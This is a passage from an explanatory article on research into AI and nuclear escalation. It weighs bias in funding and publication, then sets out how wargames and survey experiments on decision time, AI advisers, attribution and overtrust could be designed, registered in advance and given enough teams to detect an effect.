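Researchers and funders have reasons to find the subject important. The AI Frontiers commentator lists funders of work on AI and nuclear war, including the US defence and energy departments, the AI company Anthropic, and foundations such as Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Some funders may be more interested in warnings, but a defence department could prefer to hear that its systems are safe.

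The list shows who pays for the research but doesn't establish whether the money changed the results. The Smith Richardson Foundation, which is on the list, also helped to fund Costlow's study of restraint. Finding bias would require comparing studies that asked similar questions but had different funders, and checking whether their results still differed after accounting for their methods.

Publication bias would occur if journals and institutes published alarming results more readily than reassuring ones. Sceptical work can still get published. For example, CSIS published its finding that most of its comparisons showed no significant difference, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the sceptical RAND article. The Bulletin also cited AI in nuclear decision-making when it moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, the closest it has ever been. The published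 examples don't show how many reassuring studies went unpublished.

Citation bias would be easier to measure. A researcher could collect studies of similar quality, classify their conclusions without looking at their citation counts, and see whether the alarming ones received more citations. If they did, this would show that alarming findings get more attention, but not that they are wrong.

The argument that bias exaggerates the risk is strongest for news coverage. Costlow argues that reporters are more likely to quote a confident alarmist than an official who calmly weighs the odds. Headlines that treated RAND's "by 2040" almost as a date for nuclear war fit his description. A reader who knows the subject mainly through headlines will probably think researchers are more certain of disaster than they are.

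### What the two sides disagree about

Some of the disagreements are about facts, such as whether operators can detect false data in an AI warning system and whether states with vulnerable arsenals will rely more heavily on AI. Researchers could study the first question directly by giving warning crews a mixture of genuine and manipulated data. The second is harder to study because the states that matter most are also among the most secretive.

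Other disagreements are about who has to prove what. Two officials might agree that a new AI warning system is as likely to reduce the risk of nuclear war as to increase it, but one wouldn't install it until someone proves it safe, while the other would install it unless someone proves it dangerous. The first official has a strong case if the system could launch weapons, since the benefit is small and a mistake could be catastrophic. The case is weaker for software that only checks whether two radars agree, because without it a leader could face a false alarm that the software would have caught.

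Many disagreements disappear once people separate possibility from probability. RAND thinks AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly, which is compatible with the Rethink Priorities estimate because a rise from 10% to 13% over 30 years would still leave war unlikely. Costlow's reasons for restraint do not contradict a scenario in which restraint fails. Schneider can be right that false data is the most worrying cyber route even if it never leads to a nuclear launch.

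The two sides are sometimes discussing different outcomes. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report quoted in The Sociable, found "no plausible way" for AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war. A war that destroyed two cities would be consistent with that finding, so it does not refute a warning that AI might lead to the use of a nuclear weapon.

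## Designing studies that could prove an escalation claim wrong

Researchers can settle some of these disagreements by experiment if they decide in advance which result would count against the claim. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues are cautious about using wargames to test claims this way. They recommend games mainly for explaining why players act as they do, and advise designers to aim for realism rather than prediction. Tecott replies that testing a theory always involves a prediction, even if only about what becomes more likely. For example, if time pressure makes leaders more dangerous, teams with less time should use nuclear weapons more often, and a game with enough teams can show whether they do.

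### A procedure for testing a claim

1. State the claim and the result that would count against it. Schneider and colleagues did this for their cyber game by stating which teams should use nuclear weapons most if the theory of pre-emption was right.
2. Choose one link in the chain from AI to nuclear use. A game can test how players respond to a shorter deadline, for example, but not how often crises occur or whether governments will buy the software.
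3. Assign the treatment at random, after the teams have formed. An organiser who chose by hand might give the AI to the teams that seemed most comfortable with it.
4. Register the analysis in advance. This means publishing a dated plan that names the main outcome, the comparison and the rules for leaving out games. Reddie and Goldblum, for instance, left out online games that a player had abandoned. That rule is sensible, but a researcher who chose the rules after seeing the data could pick the ones that gave the most striking result.
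5. Set the sample size from the smallest effect that would matter to someone using the result.
6. Publish the materials and the result, whatever it is. If 20 groups of researchers test a treatment that has no effect, about one of them will find a "significant" effect by chance. Readers will be misled if only that group publishes.

Reddie and Goldblum's results show why the fourth step matters. Their five fullest models of the online game contain 30 estimates of how traits such as age, sex and political views relate to nuclear use. Three of the 30 are statistically significant at the 5% level, and one or two would be expected by chance alone. A reader who saw only the finding that women were less likely to fire first would think the evidence for it was much stronger than it is.

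Wargame designers often don't share their data and materials. Reddie describes wargame data as "cloistered" in slides for ISODARCO and notes that designers often treat their games as intellectual property. But Schneider and colleagues put their replication files online, and Lamparth and colleagues released their code, data and materials, except for anything that could identify a player. According to PolicyEd, the Hoover Institution's educational site, Hoover wants to create an open archive of wargames.

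### A test of decision time

A wargame could test the claim that less decision time makes nuclear use more likely. Each team of five people would act as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state that a rival has invaded. The state's warning system reports a possible missile attack on its command posts, and officers cannot confirm the report. All the teams would read the same briefing except for one line, which gives them either 10 or 60 minutes to send an order.

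An hour is longer than a real missile warning would allow. The gap is deliberately wide, for the same reason that Schneider and colleagues made their cyber exploit unrealistically powerful. If a sixfold difference in time had no effect, a difference of a few minutes would probably not matter much.

Half the teams with each time limit would also have a working AI adviser, a language model that has the briefing and answers the players' questions. The other teams would get the same facts on paper, so that the adviser changes how a team handles information but not how much it has. The researchers would use one fixed version of the model and save all its output, because the same model can give different teams different advice.

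| | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | 111 teams | 111 teams |
| No AI adviser | 111 teams | 111 teams |

Teams would receive no further news during the game. If a radar report came in after half an hour, only the teams with an hour would see it, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra time or the report had changed the decision. The game would therefore test only whether people decide differently when they have longer to think. It would leave out much of the value of time in a real crisis, which is the chance to find out that an alarm is false.

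A short deadline could also reduce nuclear use simply because teams ran out of time to fill in the form. A practice round would make this less likely. The registered plan should count a missing order as no nuclear use, and the researchers should report how many orders were missing.

Each team's decision would go on a scale:

- no change in nuclear forces
- nuclear alert
- predelegated or automated launch authority
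- a conventional attack on the rival's nuclear forces
- use of one or a few nuclear weapons
- a large nuclear attack

The main outcome would be nuclear use of any size. Facilitators would read from a script, and the people classifying the written plans would not know each team's time limit. Afterwards, the players would say how hurried they had felt. If the teams with 10 minutes felt no more hurried than the others, the shorter limit would have failed to add time pressure, and the game could not count against the claim.

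### How many teams the test needs

Suppose 9% of teams with an hour use nuclear weapons, the rate in the severe scenario of the cyber game, and the researchers want to detect a doubling to 18%. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. They also want an 80% chance of detecting the doubling if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of teams needed for each time limit is roughly

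***n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²**

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. With 9% and 18%, this gives

**7.84 × (0.0819 + 0.1476) / 0.0081 ≈ 222**

The study would therefore need 444 teams, or about 2,200 players. Schneider and colleagues took two years to run 115 teams, so at their pace the study would take nearly eight years.

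The answer depends heavily on the baseline and on the size of the effect:

| Nuclear use with 60 minutes | With 10 minutes | Teams per time limit | Players in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 | 11,400 |
| 9% | 12% | 1,630 | 16,300 |
| 9% | 18% | 222 | 2,220 |
| 9% | 27% | 68 | 680 |
| 20% | 40% | 79 | 790 |

A pilot with a few dozen teams would show whether the scenario is severe enough for any of them to use nuclear weapons. If none do, the researchers should change the scenario before paying for the full study.

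The same 444 teams can show whether the AI adviser matters overall, because 222 of them have one. Finding out whether the adviser makes a short deadline more dangerous is much harder. It means comparing the adviser's effect with and without a short deadline, and the margin of error on that comparison is twice as large. Halving it would take four times as many teams, or nearly 9,000 players. The researchers should state in their plan that they can't answer this question unless the effect is very large.

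The plan should also say how they will interpret each result. With 222 teams per time limit, the possibilities include:

| Nuclear use, 10 minutes | Nuclear use, 60 minutes | Difference in points (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 9% | 9 (2.7 to 15.3) | Less time raises nuclear use |
| 13% | 9% | 4 (−1.8 to 9.8) | Undecided |
| 9% | 9% | 0 (−5.3 to 5.3) | Less time does not double nuclear use |
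| 4% | 9% | −5 (−9.6 to −0.4) | Less time lowers nuclear use |

In the third row, the game's result proves a specific claim wrong, because a rise of nine points lies well outside the interval. The result would not rule out a claim that less time raises nuclear use by three points. If the time limit truly made no difference, a study of this size would rule out a doubling about nine times in ten.

Even with 425 online games, the standard error in Reddie and Goldblum's model is large enough that the true effect of adding tailored nuclear weapons could be anywhere from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about eight.

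### Ways to manage with fewer players

A study could measure a more common outcome, such as a nuclear alert, but it could still need a large sample. In the first scenario of the cyber game, about 40% of teams with an exploit put their forces on alert, compared with 28% of the others. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power takes about 240 teams in each group, and the game had fewer than 60. In the second scenario, almost 90% of the teams with an exploit went on alert, which leaves little room for any treatment to raise the rate. Comparing decisions across the whole scale would use more of the information. However, a shorter deadline might cause more alerts without causing more nuclear attacks, so a result about alerts cannot confirm or refute a claim about nuclear use.

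Researchers could instead have each team make several decisions. If a team makes *m* decisions with a correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent decisions. Four decisions with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones. The study would then need about 139 teams per time limit, 37% fewer than with one decision per team, whereas four independent decisions would reduce the number by 75%. A team that has already fired a nuclear weapon also faces a different situation in its next decision. Giving every team both time limits, in random order, would be more efficient because it compares each team with itself. But the players would probably guess the purpose of the study, and some would try to behave consistently.

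A third way to reach 440 teams is for 22 universities and military colleges to run 20 each. Every site should run all four versions of the game, so that a cautious group of students at one site is not all placed in the 60-minute condition. Researchers would have less control over how the game is run, since facilitators will differ however carefully they follow the script. The sites would also have to agree on every detail before any of them began.

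Online play is cheaper. Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues argued in *Next-generation wargames* (2018) that cheap game-building software and cloud computing could produce large datasets of human decisions that other researchers could replicate. Their online game later attracted 1,275 players, some of them from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. People who play alone in a browser are probably less absorbed than a team around a table, and they don't have to persuade colleagues. Using language models as players, as League and Dawson propose, would be cheaper still, but it would test the models' decisions rather than people's.

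### A test of attribution

A similar design can test how governments respond to an anonymous attack, which is one part of the claim about catalytic escalation. Every team would learn that a drone has hit its naval base during a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, killing 40 sailors. The researchers would vary two facts in the intelligence report:

| | A third party did it | Nobody knows who did it |
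|---|---|---|
| A person chose the target | Version A | Version B |
| The drone chose the target | Version C | Version D |

Investigators could plausibly learn from the wreckage that the drone chose its own target, but not who sent it. The main outcome would be whether the team launched a military strike on the rival within three days. The researchers would also record whether the team asked for proof or contacted the rival first.

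If anonymity is dangerous, strikes should be more common in versions B and D than in A and C. If autonomy is dangerous in itself, they should be more common in C and D than in A and B. Strikes are likely to be more frequent than nuclear attacks, so testing for them should take fewer players. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% takes about 90 teams on each side of the comparison, or roughly 900 players in all. Equal rates across the four versions would count against both ideas, but only as claims about how governments respond. The game could not show whether autonomous weapons make anonymous attacks more frequent.

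The same approach could add the comparison that Lamparth and colleagues' Taiwan Strait game lacks, if players in half of the sessions were told that human gunners caused the misfire.

### Experiments that have tested single links

Survey experiments use individuals instead of teams, so they need far fewer people for the same number of decisions. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, noted that little research had examined whether AI changes military decisions. In a talk at the Cato Institute, Lin-Greenberg reported that in survey experiments with US national security practitioners, AI use by friendly forces and AI use by a rival's forces each had a significant effect on what participants chose to do in a crisis. "Significant" means only that the effect was unlikely to be due to chance. Anyone citing the result as evidence of escalation would also need the effect's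 size and direction, since AI could make people more careful.

Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025) is a good example of advance registration. They registered their plans for an experiment on automated nuclear threats against Estonia's defenders, then ran it with British members of parliament and two samples of the public. They compared an ambiguous Russian threat with explicit nuclear threats that either people or an automated system would carry out. Explicit threats were more believable than ambiguous ones, whether or not they involved automation. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence for an extra effect of automation "somewhat inconsistent".

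The sample of politicians was also small. If 100 of them had been split evenly between the human and automated threats, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 20 percentage points, well above the reported rise of about 9% in support for withdrawing.

The threats also had drawbacks for the side making them. Compared with an ambiguous threat, an automated one made the British public more willing to raise military spending and less willing to support nuclear disarmament. A government that expected this reaction might decide against automating its threats.

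Other experiments have studied overtrust directly. In a 2022 survey by Horowitz and Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university.

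Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had been through extensive testing or was still in training. This task is much closer to an officer's split-second decision than a three-hour wargame is.

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They switched 8.5% of the time after advice from a well-tested adviser and 4.6% after advice from one still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to them. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

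Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the public had more reason to take advice, because their own answers were barely better than chance. In the practice rounds, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 77% for the cadets. To isolate the effect of training, researchers could give half of a group of cadets a short course on how AI systems fail and then compare the two halves.

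The experiment also counted the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues give a real example from 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. A study that measured only overtrust would miss such errors, and could make a system look more dangerous than the people it advises.

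### Do officials respond as the public does?

Officials are hard to recruit, so researchers need to know whether members of the public can stand in for them. Reddie and Goldblum cite 2022 work by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who found little quantitative evidence of gaps between elites and other people. Expertise had only a small effect in Reddie and Goldblum's own game, which is consistent with Kertzer's finding.

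A study of the public can show what makes officials more or less willing to use nuclear weapons, even if it misjudges how often they would use them. Suppose a short deadline raises nuclear use from 20% to 25% among the public, and from 5% to 10% among officials. A study of the public would greatly overestimate how often officials use nuclear weapons, but it would correctly estimate the deadline's five-point effect. Researchers could therefore measure an effect with a large public sample, then use a smaller group of officials to check whether their response is very different.

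Schwartz and Horowitz found that members of the public thought an automated system was more likely than a human-controlled one to cause accidental nuclear use, but the effect was not statistically significant among politicians. This does not show that the two groups disagree, because an effect of the same size can be significant in a large sample but not in a small one. The researchers would need to test the difference between the two effects directly.

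### Studies that opponents design together

If a sceptic and someone who fears AI design a wargame together, neither can later dismiss the result by saying the game was too extreme or too mild. Before it begins, the sceptic might predict that a 10-minute deadline will raise nuclear use by three points at most, and the other that it will raise it by at least nine. Each would also write down how far a given result would change their mind. The study could still find a rise of six points, which fits neither prediction, but they would then be disagreeing about the size of the effect rather than the design of the game.

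Research institutes in rival countries, such as the United States and China, could agree on one wargame script, translate it and run it with their own officials. This would begin to fill a serious gap, since very few Russian or Chinese players appear in the published games.

Opponents can also forecast events that should come before a nuclear crisis if the warnings are right. They might forecast whether a nuclear-armed state will publicly acknowledge, by the end of 2028, a false alarm that involved AI, or whether two nuclear-armed states will exchange fire after an incident with an uncrewed ship. Experts could give private estimates and receive feedback, as in other structured surveys, but here they would learn within a few years whose forecasts were right.

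A common way to score such forecasts is the average squared error, where lower is better. Suppose two of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 20% chance scores 0.16, and one who gave each a 60% chance scores 0.32. The two sides have to disagree about how likely the events are. If both expect more drones at sea, their arrival favours neither. Secrecy could also distort the scores, because a government that hides its false alarms would make the more worried forecaster look wrong.

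### What no study can measure

No experiment can reproduce the fear of a leader who believes that missiles are in the air, because researchers cannot ethically convince players that their families are about to die. But Tecott suggests that virtual reality could make games more immersive, and researchers could keep willing players awake for a night.

Outside researchers also can't test secret systems, and a commercial language model in a classroom may behave very differently from the software in a real warning centre. Governments could run the same experiments with their own crews and equipment, though they would probably classify the results.

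A game also cannot provide the yearly risk of nuclear war, even if it measures the effect of a deadline perfectly. Suppose a shorter deadline doubles nuclear use in the game from 9% to 18%, while the real rate without the shorter deadline is 0.1% per crisis. In a real crisis, the shorter deadline would add 0.1 percentage points of risk if the doubling carries over, but nine points if the nine-point rise does. With one crisis every two years, and AI shortening the deadline in 40% of them, the added risk would be either 0.02 or 1.8 percentage points a year. The game results cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth.
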